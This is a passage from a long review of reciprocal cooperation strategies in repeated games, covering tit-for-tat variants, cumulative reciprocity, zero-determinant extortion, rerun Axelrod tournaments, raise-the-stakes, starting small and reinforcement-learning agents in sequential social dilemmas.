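| Cumulative reciprocity, tolerance of 1 | Neither player retaliates | 1 |

If an agent and its partner both play tit-for-tat and the agent defects by mistake, the partner copies the defection in the next round while the agent returns to cooperation. The agent then copies the partner's defection, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 it earned before. Another mistake can restore cooperation, but it can also leave both players defecting.

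The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives a formula for how often two players cooperate in the long run when both react only to each other's last action. If they cooperate with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection, each cooperates in a share *q*/(1 − *p* + *q*) of all rounds. For two tit-for-tat players who make mistakes in 1 percent of their moves, *p* is 0.99 and *q* is 0.01, so the share is one half. The share would still be one half if mistakes were a thousand times rarer, because the players would make fewer mistakes but take longer to recover from each one. With the same 1 percent of mistakes, forgiving 10 percent of defections raises cooperation to about 92 percent of rounds. Forgiving a third of defections raises it only to 97 percent, so a small amount of forgiveness provides most of the benefit.

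Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a single mistake has no effect. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation, and it averages 4 a round while the agent averages 1.5.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. If two players using it are cooperating and one defects by mistake, that player earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The strategy does badly against an unconditional defector because it alternates between cooperating and defecting. The defector averages 3 a round, as much as it would earn from mutual cooperation.

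### Keeping a running balance

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, proposed a strategy that uses the whole history of the game but has to remember only one number, which is how many more times the partner has defected than the agent has. The agent cooperates while this number stays within a fixed tolerance and defects otherwise.

With a tolerance of 1, the agent overlooks its partner's first mistake. If the partner makes a second one, the imbalance rises to 2 and the agent defects once, which brings the imbalance back to 1. The partner has suffered fewer defections than the agent, so it keeps cooperating and no echo starts. Even with a tolerance of 0, the agent retaliates only once for each mistake.

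An unconditional defector gains little from this agent, which with a tolerance of 1 cooperates twice and then always defects. But once the agent has stopped cooperating, it resumes only if its partner cooperates first and accepts a defection in return. A partner that only matches the agent's moves will never do so.

A running balance also depends on both players seeing the same history. When a player defects by mistake and both notice, one player's count goes up by 1 and the other's goes down by 1, so they cannot both be above the tolerance. If players sometimes misread each other's actions, each may conclude that the other has defected too often. They would then both defect, which leaves both counts unchanged, and only another error could end the mutual defection.

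In simulations by Li and colleagues, cumulative reciprocity tolerated errors and could spread even in a population of defectors. It also predicted people's choices in an online experiment better than other rules, especially when errors occurred. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related rule, in which an agent counts how often the two players' actions have been consistent and cooperates once the count passes a threshold. In simulations, this agent outperformed a range of strategies that remember one or two rounds.

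### How fast the reciprocation rule repairs a mistake

In the graded donation game, two reciprocating agents undo an error in steps of *R*. A one-round drop of *g* from full cooperation takes about *g*/*R* rounds to repair. With *R* = 0.1, a complete defection takes ten rounds to repair.

Under generous tit-for-tat, each response closes a fixed share *q* of the remaining gap to full cooperation. With *q* = 0.1, a complete defection leads to further drops of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, which add up to 9. Under the reciprocation rule with *R* = 0.1, the further drops are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, which add up to only 4.5. The reciprocation rule therefore loses half as much cooperation after the defection, while both strategies give an unconditional defector 0.1 a round.

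The same advantage appears when two agents start with no cooperation. Two reciprocating agents reach a cooperation level of 1 in the tenth round, while two agents with *q* = 0.1 reach only 0.65. Each agent with *q* = 0.1 falls short by 18 in total, compared with 9 for each reciprocating agent.

More generosity speeds up recovery. With *q* = 1/3, the further drops after a complete defection add up to 2. The reciprocation rule with *R* = 0.1 still does better after drops smaller than 0.5, but worse after larger ones. But the more generous agent also gives a defector 0.33 a round, more than three times as much.

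### How much generosity is safe

Generosity also weakens the partner's reason to cooperate. If the partner raises its level by 0.1, it pays 0.1 at once. A generous agent then raises its own level by 0.1 times (1 − *q*), which is worth 0.3 times (1 − *q*) to the partner. For general costs and benefits, cooperating pays only if *b*(1 − *q*) is greater than *c*, or

*q* < 1 − *c*/*b*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, generosity has to stay below 2/3. At 2/3, the partner earns 2 a round whatever it does. Above 2/3, it earns the most by never cooperating.

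The reciprocation rule matches each increase in a partner's cooperation in full until the partner reaches 1 − *R*, and returns nothing more for increases beyond that. A generous agent with *q* = 0.1 returns only 0.09 for each increase of 0.1, but it does so up to full cooperation. A partner that stays at 0.9 therefore earns 2.1 a round from the reciprocating agent and 1.83 from the generous one, compared with the 2 it would earn from either by cooperating fully.

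Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, analyse this kind of problem for any finite number of cooperation levels. In an additive game, such as the donation game, each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on its own action and a part that depends on its partner's. They use their earlier finding that, in these games, at least one of the best replies to a strategy that reacts only to its partner's last action is to repeat one action forever. Two copies of such a strategy are therefore in equilibrium if no constant action earns more against the strategy than the copies earn against each other. Generous tit-for-tat meets this condition in the donation game if *q* is no more than 1 − *c*/*b*, but the reciprocation rule does not, because a partner that always plays 0.9 earns more against it than another copy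 of the rule does.

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is not additive, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The partner's most tempting plan here is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. A single defection gains it 2. If it cooperates in the next round, the agent retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the partner then loses 3. The defection brings no net gain if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so the agent's generosity, *q*, can be at most 1/3. Constant defection would become worthwhile only above 1/2. At the limit of 1/3, the agent averages 2/3 a round against an unconditional defector, compared with 1 for tit-for-tat.

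### Combining the two responses

The reciprocation rule is weak at the top of the range, where generous tit-for-tat is strong. An agent could therefore add 0.1 when its partner's cooperation is at or below 0.8, and close half of the remaining gap to full cooperation when it is higher. It would answer 0.8 with 0.9, 0.9 with 0.95, and 1 with 1. A partner that held back at 0.9 would earn 1.95 a round, so it would do better to cooperate fully. Two such agents would lose only 0.2 more than two ordinary reciprocating agents as they climbed toward full cooperation, and a defector would still get 0.1 a round.

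This combination is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested it. The agent would have to tell a partner at 0.9 from one at 1, which the particle filter may not be able to do. The combination would also matter less in Damer and Gini's random games, where full cooperation adds little to partial cooperation.

One advantage of the flat top is that it keeps cooperation nearly full with a partner that always gives 0.05 less than it received. With that partner, a generous agent with *q* = 0.1 would end up at 0.55 and the partner at 0.5, because the agent adds less as cooperation rises, and its addition falls below 0.05 once the partner gives more than 0.5.

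### Strategies that control the division of payoffs

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. McAvoy and Hauert showed that such strategies also exist in games with a continuous range of actions.

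In the graded donation game, suppose an agent always cooperates at half its partner's previous level. Over a long game, its average level is then half of its partner's average *y*. The agent averages a payoff of 3*y* − 0.5*y* = 2.5*y*, and the partner averages 1.5*y* − *y* = 0.5*y*. The agent therefore earns five times as much as its partner, and the partner cannot change this ratio. The partner earns the most by cooperating fully, which gives it 0.5 and the agent 2.5. McAvoy and Hauert call strategies of this kind extortionate.

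Under a generous zero-determinant strategy, the agent takes most of any loss in payoff relative to full mutual cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat is one of these strategies in the graded donation game. With *q* = 1/3, the agent's average payoff falls short of 2, the payoff from full mutual cooperation, by about 2.3 times as much as its partner's does. Tit-for-tat gives both players the same average payoff, so McAvoy and Hauert class it as fair. The reciprocation rule also fixes a linear relationship between the players' average payoffs, with the partner averaging exactly 0.4 more than the agent as long as the partner's cooperation never goes above 0.9.

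Any rule that rewards small concessions lets a partner get more in return than those concessions are worth. How much the partner can gain depends on whether the reward grows with the concession. If an agent gave twice what it received, a partner could give 0.5, receive 1, and earn 2.5 while the agent earned 0.5. Under the reciprocation rule, the extra reward stays at 0.1, so the partner's advantage cannot grow.

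An extortionate partner therefore does poorly against the rule. If it returns half of what it receives, the agent's cooperation settles at 0.2 and the partner's at 0.1. The partner then earns 0.5, five times the agent's 0.1, but it would earn 1.1 by returning 80 percent and 2.1 by returning 90 percent. A partner that adjusts its share to raise its own payoff would thus become less extortionate. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that encourage fairness in this way "unbending". An agent that looked for its own best reply would instead give in, because each extra concession to an extortionate partner brings it a small gain.

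People sometimes give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. In an earlier experiment that McAvoy and Hauert cite, people punished extortion by refusing to cooperate fully, and generous programs did better than extortionate ones.

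### Axelrod's tournament, run again

Much of tit-for-tat's reputation comes from Axelrod's two tournaments, which drew 14 and then 63 entries. Axelrod ran the second tournament only once, so chance may have affected the result. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code for the entries and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Each pair of strategies played five games of 63 to 308 rounds.

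Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of these tournaments, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. Borufsen's strategy usually plays like tit-for-tat, but it has ways to escape alternating defections and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the partner seems random or very uncooperative.

The entries suited tit-for-tat. They cooperated in 75 percent of their moves on average, and many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of all moves at random, cooperation fell to 65 percent and Borufsen's strategy came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

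In another test, Knight and colleagues added the entries from Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's later tournament, which included zero-determinant strategies. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first with an average of 2.834 points a round. Borufsen's strategy came second with 2.825, generous tit-for-tat with *q* = 0.33 third with 2.819, and tit-for-tat fourth with 2.812. Generosity did no harm among mostly cooperative strategies, but the scores are too close to show that it was a large advantage.

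Tit-for-tat did less well when Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with 209 newer strategies, mostly from published research. The winner was a lookup table tuned by an evolutionary algorithm, and most of the other leading strategies had also been trained automatically. Omega tit-for-tat, a variant that can break out of alternating defections, came third. Borufsen's strategy ranked highest among the original entries, in sixteenth place, ahead of tit-for-tat.

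### Larger and more varied tournaments

A strategy's score depends heavily on which other strategies take part. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) recounts how a University of Southampton team submitted 60 strategies to an anniversary tournament in 2004. The strategies recognised one another and sacrificed their own scores to help a few of the others, and the team took the top three places.

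Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, reduced this dependence by running about 45,600 tournaments. For each set of tournaments, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a pool of 195. Some tournaments had a fixed number of rounds, some ended at random, and some included noise, which occasionally flipped a move to its opposite. They ranked each strategy from 0 (first place) to 1 (last).

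Tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the rankings in tournaments with a fixed length and no noise. Its median rank was 0.34, compared with 0.007 for the best strategy. Researchers had trained ten of the top fifteen strategies against a large part of the same pool, an advantage those strategies might not have against unfamiliar partners. No strategy did best in every kind of tournament.

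Glynatsi and colleagues also found that strategies that cooperated more often after a partner had exploited them tended to rank lower. In their statistical model of the fixed-length tournaments without noise, going from never cooperating after exploitation to always doing so is associated with a fall of 0.30 on the ranking scale. With noise in up to 10 percent of moves, the fall is only 0.06. If the relationship holds for small changes, a generosity of 0.1 would lower a strategy's rank by about three places in a field of 100 without noise, and by less than one place with it. These are correlations across very different strategies, so they do not show what would happen if a particular strategy became more generous.

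In the 2020 version of Glynatsi and Knight's study, tit-for-two-tats came third across all noisy tournaments. Noise in those tournaments ranged up to 100 percent, at which point every player does the opposite of what it intends. In tournaments with noise below 50 percent, tit-for-two-tats was not among the top fifteen strategies.

None of these tournaments appears to have included the reciprocation rule. They all used games with two labelled actions, so they could not test how the rule responds to intermediate levels of cooperation or how it works in games without a cooperative action. The most similar entrant is generous tit-for-tat. Its results suggest that always offering a little cooperation lowers a player's score only slightly when partners are cooperative or error-prone, but the rule itself remains untested against a varied field. Glynatsi and colleagues also mention Adaptive Tit for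 Tat, which, like the reciprocating agent, keeps an updated estimate of its partner's behaviour.

### What happens in a population

In evolutionary models, unlike tournaments, successful strategies spread, and forgiving ones may need help to get started. Discover magazine reported that Nowak and Sigmund found generous cooperators could take over only after harsher strategies had cleared the way.

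Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members copied successful strategies and sometimes switched to random ones. Each strategy's moves depended on the last one or two rounds. In populations of 100, cooperation often failed. With 1,000 or more members and frequent random switches, cooperation in the donation game was almost complete, even when cooperating cost more than 99 percent of the benefit it gave.

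Nowak found that when cooperation collapsed, the cause was usually excessive leniency. Among cooperators, a very forgiving player earns about as much as a strict one, so a population can gradually become more forgiving until defectors can exploit it. In large populations, frequent random switches between strategies maintained a mixture that slowed this drift.

The reciprocation level could drift in the same way. Once two reciprocating agents cooperate fully, they earn 2 each whatever their *R*. But if *R* rose above 2/3, a defector would earn more than 2 from them and could spread.

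Even with *R* = 0.1, a population of reciprocating agents could be invaded by a strategy that follows the same rule but never goes above 0.9. Ignoring the initial rise in cooperation, the newcomer earns 2.1 with a reciprocating agent, while two reciprocating agents earn only 2 each. Two newcomers earn 1.8 each, still more than the 1.7 that a reciprocating agent earns with a newcomer. The newcomers would therefore take over, and a strategy that stopped at 0.8 could then replace them in the same way. Agents that closed half the gap to full cooperation when their partner was above 0.8 would keep the first newcomer out, because it would earn only 1.95 with them.

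## What is known about other rules that raise cooperation in small steps?

In 1998, ten years before Damer and Gini published their rule, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a strategy called raise the stakes, which was meant to withstand partners that give slightly less than they receive. Van den Bergh and Dewitte, in *The robustness of the "Raise-The-Stakes" strategy*, call this behavior subtle cheating. Animals can vary how much food they share or how long they groom each other, so an individual can cheat without openly defecting.

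### Raise the stakes

An agent that raises the stakes opens with a small investment. After each round, it compares its partner's investment with its own. If the partner gave at least as much, the agent gives a little more next time. If the partner gave less, the agent drops to the partner's level. A reciprocating agent adds *R* to its partner's level even when the partner gave less than the agent did.

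The table shows both rules in the graded donation game, with steps of 0.1 and both agents starting at 0.5. The matcher returns what it just received, and the undercutter returns 0.05 less. The first number in each cell is the agent's level and the second is its partner's.

| Round | Raise the stakes, matcher | Reciprocation rule, matcher | Raise the stakes, undercutter | Reciprocation rule, undercutter |
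|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.60 |

The two rules behave identically with the matcher. With the undercutter, cooperation falls to almost nothing under raising the stakes, and the agent averages a payoff of 0, while the reciprocating agent reaches full cooperation and earns 1.85 a round.

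The stricter rule gives a partner better reasons to cooperate fully. Suppose a partner always gives 0.9. An agent that raises the stakes alternates between 0.9 and 1, because it drops back each time it has given more than its partner. The partner then earns an average of 1.95 a round, less than the 2 it would get for full cooperation. It would earn 2.1 from a reciprocating agent.

The outcome of raising the stakes also depends on the order of moves. In the table, the partner sees the agent's move before choosing its own. If both move at once, a matcher copies what the agent gave a round earlier. The agent mistakes this delay for undercutting, and the two swap levels of 0.5 and 0.6 forever. If two agents that raise the stakes move at once and one slips from 1 to 0.7, they also alternate, between 0.7 and 0.8, from then on. Two reciprocating agents would return to full cooperation after three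 more rounds.

If the rule is taken literally, an agent facing an unconditional defector makes a new offer of 0.1 every second round, because two gifts of 0 count as a match. It loses 0.05 a round on average, half as much as a reciprocating agent.

Roberts and Sherratt simulated a strategy called "raise the stakes" among several other simple strategies, some of which cheated. According to Van den Bergh and Dewitte, it caused cooperation to emerge. It could spread in a population that did not cooperate at all, and its low opening offer protected it from exploitation. When Sherratt and Roberts later added mistakes to their simulations, strategies of this kind became less generous as mistakes became more likely. In Van den Bergh and Dewitte's own experiment, people raised their gifts when a partner matched them and lowered them when a partner undercut them, but their first gifts were much larger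 than the minimum.

### Does the strategy evolve into defection?

Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli replied in 1999 that the raise-the-stakes strategy would not last. The original simulations compared a limited list of strategies. According to Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, evolution gradually lowers investments if they can instead change slightly from one generation to the next. Doebeli was reviewing his own criticism, but it is reasonable, because a strategy that beats a few rivals may still lose to a version of itself that invests slightly less.

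Whether the reciprocation rule is vulnerable depends on which part of it can change. Agents that lower the upper limit to 0.9 can take over, as the last section explained, but the size of the addition is not vulnerable in the same way. In a long graded donation game with simultaneous moves, a newcomer that adds 0.05 in a population that adds 0.1 earns 2.65 less in total than its neighbours earn with each other. It gives a little less while cooperation is rising, but it also slows that rise. A newcomer that adds 0.2 earns 2.7 more than the neighbours earn with each other.

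In this illustration, evolution would therefore push *R* up, but only to about 0.5, where two agents reach full cooperation in the second round. That is still below 2/3, the point at which unconditional defectors could spread. So Killingback and Doebeli's objection does apply to the reciprocation rule, but because of the rule's upper limit, not its small steps.

### Opening offer, slope and intercept

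Lindi Wahl and Martin Nowak studied a broader family of rules in 1999, the linear reactive strategies. Three numbers define each strategy: an opening offer, a slope *k* and an intercept *d*. After the first round, an agent whose partner gave *y* gives

*ky* + *d*

within the limits of the game. Tit-for-tat has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The reciprocation rule has a slope of 1 and an intercept of *R*, and generous tit-for-tat has a slope of 1 − *q* and an intercept of *q*.

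If the slope *k* is below 1, two copies of a strategy with intercept *d* settle at *d*/(1 − *k*), or at full cooperation if that is lower. For example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.1, they settle at 0.5 wherever they start. To reach full cooperation, the slope and intercept have to add up to at least 1. If they add up to more than 1, the agent cooperates fully with some partners that cooperate less than fully. According to Wahl and Nowak, a strategy that resists defectors has to be generous and has to cooperate fully only with partners that do the same. Among strategies that reach full cooperation, only those whose slope and intercept add up to exactly 1 can meet both requirements. Generous tit-for-tat is one of these, but the slope and intercept of the reciprocation rule add up to 1.1.

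Errors also limit when cooperation can get started. Wahl and Nowak show that *b*(1 − *p*) must be greater than *c*, where *p* is the error rate. This allows a high error rate when cooperation is worth a lot. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the condition holds if errors affect fewer than two thirds of moves. With *b* = 1.2, the limit is one sixth. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so cooperation can fail at much lower error rates.

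Wahl and Nowak found that more cooperative strategies generally replace even those that resist defectors, and that defectors eventually replace the more cooperative ones. Evolution then either cycles or settles into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Doebeli and Hauert conclude more generally that cooperation is hard to maintain when investments depend only on what the partner has just given. The upward pressure on *R* resembles the first half of Wahl and Nowak's cycle, but on its own it stops before defectors can invade.

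### Investing according to the payoff received

In 2002, Killingback and Doebeli proposed a rule in which an agent's next investment is *k* times its own last payoff plus a constant *d*, so the agent doesn't have to observe its partner. Doebeli and Hauert report that cooperative strategies of this kind evolved and persisted if small investments brought large enough benefits. They compare this result with the success of win-stay, lose-shift in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

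The payoff-based rule can behave much like the reciprocation rule. In the graded donation game with *k* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, two agents that both give 0.1 earn 0.2 each, so each next gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. They then earn 0.4 each and move to 0.3, climbing exactly as two reciprocating agents do. With a partner that always gives *y*, the agent settles at about *y* + 0.067. It therefore ends up giving an unconditional defector about 0.067 a round, whereas a reciprocating agent would give 0.1.

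The similarity holds only when payoffs reflect the partner's behaviour in a simple way. In Damer and Gini's random games, the agent would often reward a partner that had done nothing for it.

Payoff-based rules may also not persist. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, show that some slightly different strategy can always invade them. When returns diminish, investment is most productive at the level where a small increase by both players leaves their payoffs unchanged. An agent that looks only at its payoff can't detect such an increase, so it won't follow it.

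### Why matching exactly may be the most stable response

André and Day's analysis covers any rule that responds to the partner's last move and leads to a stable level of giving. A player's incentive to give more or less depends on the slope of the response around that level, *k*, which is the number of units the player gets back for each extra unit it gives. Here *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of one more unit at that level. An extra unit costs the player *c* and brings back *bk*, so the player gains by giving less if *bk* is less than *c* and by giving more if *bk* is greater. The level is in balance when *bk* = *c*.

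In one of André and Day's examples, giving *u* costs *u*² and benefits the partner by 2*u*. Giving slightly more costs 2*u* per extra unit and benefits the partner by 2, so with a slope of *k* the balance lies at *u* = *k*. A population with a slope of 0.5 can settle at 0.5, where each player earns 0.75. With a slope of 1, it settles at 1, where each player earns 1, the most the pair can achieve. Every slope from 0 to 1 has a different balance point, which is why earlier researchers could not find a single stable strategy.

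André and Day then looked at what happens when a few newcomers meet each other. As an example calculated from the paper's formulas, suppose the population is at 0.5, and newcomers respond with a slope of 0.9 and give 0.55 to residents. A newcomer earns 0.7475 with a resident, only 0.0025 less than two residents earn together. But two newcomers settle at 0.775 and earn about 0.95 each, so newcomers do better than residents overall once they make up about 2 percent of the population. With smaller deviations, even fewer newcomers are needed. Only a slope of exactly 1 prevents this, because the players are then already at the best level for the pair.

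A slope of 1 doesn't start cooperation, so the stable strategy also has to open with the best level of cooperation, which the agent must know before the first round. This makes the strategy a graded version of tit-for-tat, and a partner can exploit it on the first move in the same way.

Under the reciprocation rule, the slope falls from 1 to 0 once the partner's cooperativeness reaches 1 − *R*. By André and Day's condition, a partner above that level gains by giving less.

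The rule has a second problem in their example, where players can give up to 2. Two agents that set their giving directly and kept adding 0.1 would go past 1 and stop at 2, where each would earn 4 − 4 = 0 and lose all the gains from cooperation. Damer and Gini's attitudes avoid this. An agent with attitude *A* weighs its own cost of *u*² against *A* times the benefit of 2*u*, so it gives *u* = *A*, and because its attitude stops at 1, it never gives more than 1.

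The claim that exact matching is the only stable strategy assumes that the players interact long enough for the early rounds not to matter, but the early rounds are the main reason for adding anything to a partner's level of cooperation. André and Day also had to introduce exact matching into their simulations by hand, because random changes almost never produced it. They give this as one reason why Wahl and Nowak's simulations had not settled on exact matching, but they argue that a rule as simple as copying would arise easily in nature.

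The same analysis also allows for slower matching, in which an agent moves only part of the way from its own last level of cooperation towards its partner's. The agent still ends up at the same level as its partner, but it reacts less to a single mistake. André and Day expect errors to favour this inertia, for much the same reason that Wang and colleagues smooth their estimates.

### Fixed and floating reciprocation

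Gleb Polevoy, Mathijs de Weerdt and Catholijn Jonker of Delft University of Technology started from the other end. They took it for granted that people and software agents reciprocate, and asked where this leads. Their model draws on older models of arms races and of arguments between spouses. In *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation* (Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker, 2018), each agent has a kindness, which is also its first action, and a reciprocation coefficient *r* between 0 and 1. For two agents, the next action is one of the following:

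- **Fixed:** (1 − *r*) times the agent's kindness, plus *r* times its partner's last action.
- **Floating:** (1 − *r*) times the agent's own last action, plus *r* times its partner's last action.

A fixed agent keeps returning to its original disposition, while a floating agent updates only from its position in the previous round. The floating update is the same as André and Day's gradual matching.

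Two floating agents converge to a common level. If their kindnesses are *k*₁ and *k*₂ and their coefficients *r*₁ and *r*₂, this level is

(*r*₂*k*₁ + *r*₁*k*₂)/(*r*₁ + *r*₂)

so the agent that responds less has more influence on the outcome. With kindnesses of 0 and 0.5 and coefficients of 0.2 and 0.7, the two meet at 1/9, much closer to the unresponsive and unkind agent. If one agent is fixed and the other floating, both normally end up at the fixed agent's kindness. Two fixed agents usually stay apart, with the first approaching

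[(1 − *r*₁)*k*₁ + *r*₁(1 − *r*₂)*k*₂]/(1 − *r*₁*r*₂)

Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker, in *The Convergence of Reciprocation*, sum this up as "persistence makes the interaction go your way".

All these actions are weighted averages, so neither agent can become kinder than the kinder one was at the start. Two agents that start with a kindness of 0 stay at 0. The model has no counterpart to *R*, and it describes how partners split an existing difference in generosity, but not how they create more generosity.

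In *The Game of Reciprocation Habits*, Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2016) find that when agents can choose their habits, the less kind agent should adjust to the kinder one, which benefits both. For example, suppose two fixed agents with kindnesses of 0.2 and 0.8 and coefficients of 0.5 play the graded donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. The less kind agent settles at 0.4 and earns 1.4, while the kinder one settles at 0.6 and earns 0.6. If the less kind agent raises its coefficient to 1, so that it copies its partner, both settle at 0.8 and each earns 1.6.

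This advice holds only if the kinder agent is responsive enough. For two fixed agents in this game, its coefficient has to be above 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. If the kinder agent's coefficient is 0.2, the less kind agent earns 1.84 by never adjusting and 1.6 by copying. A kind agent that wants to lead by example therefore has to be firm, but not so firm that its partner gains nothing by following. Polevoy and colleagues measure payoffs only after the interaction has settled, and they assume that each agent knows the other's kindness and habits. Economists have studied the problem facing an agent that doesn't know them under the name "starting small".

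### Starting small with an unknown partner

Economists usually attribute starting with small stakes to uncertainty about the partner or to impatience. In the impatience argument, rising stakes make the future more important relative to the present. Joel Watson showed in 1999 and 2002 that rising stakes can be key to supporting cooperation in long relationships.

A rough calculation in the donation game shows how much rising levels can help. Suppose that a defection would end cooperation for good and that *b* is three times *c*. If levels stay constant, cooperation is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least one third. If levels doubled every round without end, a chance of one sixth would be enough. In the graded donation game, however, levels stop at 1, where the threshold returns to one third, so rising levels alone cannot keep a very impatient partner cooperating fully.

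Uncertainty about the partner matters even in a very short relationship. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) model two people playing two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some people always cooperate, some never do, and most cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same. Nobody knows which kind of partner they have. The total stakes are fixed at 10, and the question is how to divide them between the two rounds.

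In a stage with stakes of *x*, each player can keep *x* or give the other 3*x*. This is a donation game with the same ratio of benefit to cost as the earlier examples. Each player gets 3*x* if both cooperate and *x* if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4*x*.

Moving stakes into the second stage makes early cooperation less risky and gives selfish players more reason to cooperate at first, because they have more to lose later. For example, the stakes might be 4 and then 6, with a partner who cooperates in the first stage and continues only if both players cooperated. A player then earns 12 + 24 = 36 by cooperating and then defecting, but only 16 + 6 = 22 by defecting twice, so a selfish player cooperates in the first stage.

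But this also makes early cooperation weaker evidence that a player isn't selfish. If the first stage is worth almost nothing, a selfish player loses almost nothing by cooperating in it, and the temptation to defect in the second stage is greatest. Stakes of 9 and then 1 would expose the selfish player, who now earns 37 by defecting at once and 31 by pretending to be cooperative, but would leave little to gain from cooperating in the second stage. The main theoretical result is that the players' joint payoff is highest when they start small, but not too small.

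In 2006, James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson tested two-stage games in which the stakes were divided between the stages. In five sessions, 110 people each played 20 games, never meeting the same partner twice, and a computer chose the division at random. Joint payoffs were highest when about a third of the stakes were in the first stage. Andreoni and colleagues later let both players propose a division, and the computer picked one of the two proposals.

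The players moved towards the same division, with about a third first, and it again brought the highest joint payoffs. They also cooperated more than players who had received the same division by chance. One possible reason is that a sensible proposal suggests that the person who made it understands the game and intends to cooperate, although players were not told whose proposal the computer had picked.

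For an agent with *R* = 0.1, the theory implies that the first few rounds are weak evidence of how a partner will behave at full cooperation, because a partner that returns 0.1 has risked very little. The agent nevertheless raises its level by the same amount at every stage. It protects itself by raising its level gradually and cutting it right after a defection.

The players in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment could not adjust their stakes in this way, because they fixed the division of the stakes before the first move. A partner's early behaviour could change whether they cooperated in the second stage, but not how much was at stake. The experiment supports starting small, but it did not test a rule that raises the stakes step by step in response to the partner.

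## Does the rule work for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and what are the alternatives?

Wang and colleagues tested a rule of that kind in 2018 with software agents that play simple video games. An agent sees an image of the board and moves a square or turns round, but it never sees its partner's rewards. Because cooperation takes a long series of such moves, Wang and colleagues measure the cooperativeness of an agent's whole policy, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. They call a game a sequential prisoner's dilemma if it has two policies whose long-run payoffs against each other rank in the same order as the payoffs in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

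The experiments used two games. In Fruit Gathering, which Joel Leibo and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for 20 frames. A defecting agent fires often to keep the apples for itself. Apple-Pear has one apple and one pear. The blue agent gets 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, the red agent gets the reverse, and every step subtracts 0.01. A cooperative agent leaves its partner's favourite fruit alone.

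### From two policies to a full scale

Training a separate policy for every degree of cooperation would take too long, so Wang and colleagues trained only one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player. Both policies maximise a weighted sum of the two players' rewards, much like the payoffs in Damer and Gini's modified game. In Fruit Gathering, the weight on the partner's reward was 0 for the defecting policy and 0.5 for the cooperative one. In Apple-Pear, a single learner controlled both agents during training. The cooperative policy weighted both rewards equally, while the defecting policy put 0.75 on the agent's own reward and 0.25 on its partner's. This amounts to an attitude of one third, so even the defecting agent gives some weight to its partner's reward. It still takes the partner's fruit, because half a point for itself counts as 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and a full point for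 its partner counts as 0.25.

The agent gets the degrees in between by mixing the two policies' action probabilities:

mixed policy = *w* × cooperative policy + (1 − *w*) × defecting policy

The weight *w*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the agent's cooperativeness. If the cooperative policy fires the beam 2 percent of the time in some position and the defecting policy fires it 42 percent of the time, an agent with *w* = 0.5 fires it 22 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues matched policies at eleven values of *w* against each other, greater cooperativeness lowered an agent's own reward and raised its partner's, as expected in a prisoner's dilemma.

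Wang and colleagues point out that this scale gives only an order: a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. Two agents can still increase their cooperation by each adding *R* to the other's level, because they only need to use the same scale. But a small *R* no longer guarantees a small loss. If most of the sacrifice happens between 0 and 0.1, an agent that keeps offering 0.1 could lose a lot.

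### Reading cooperativeness from images

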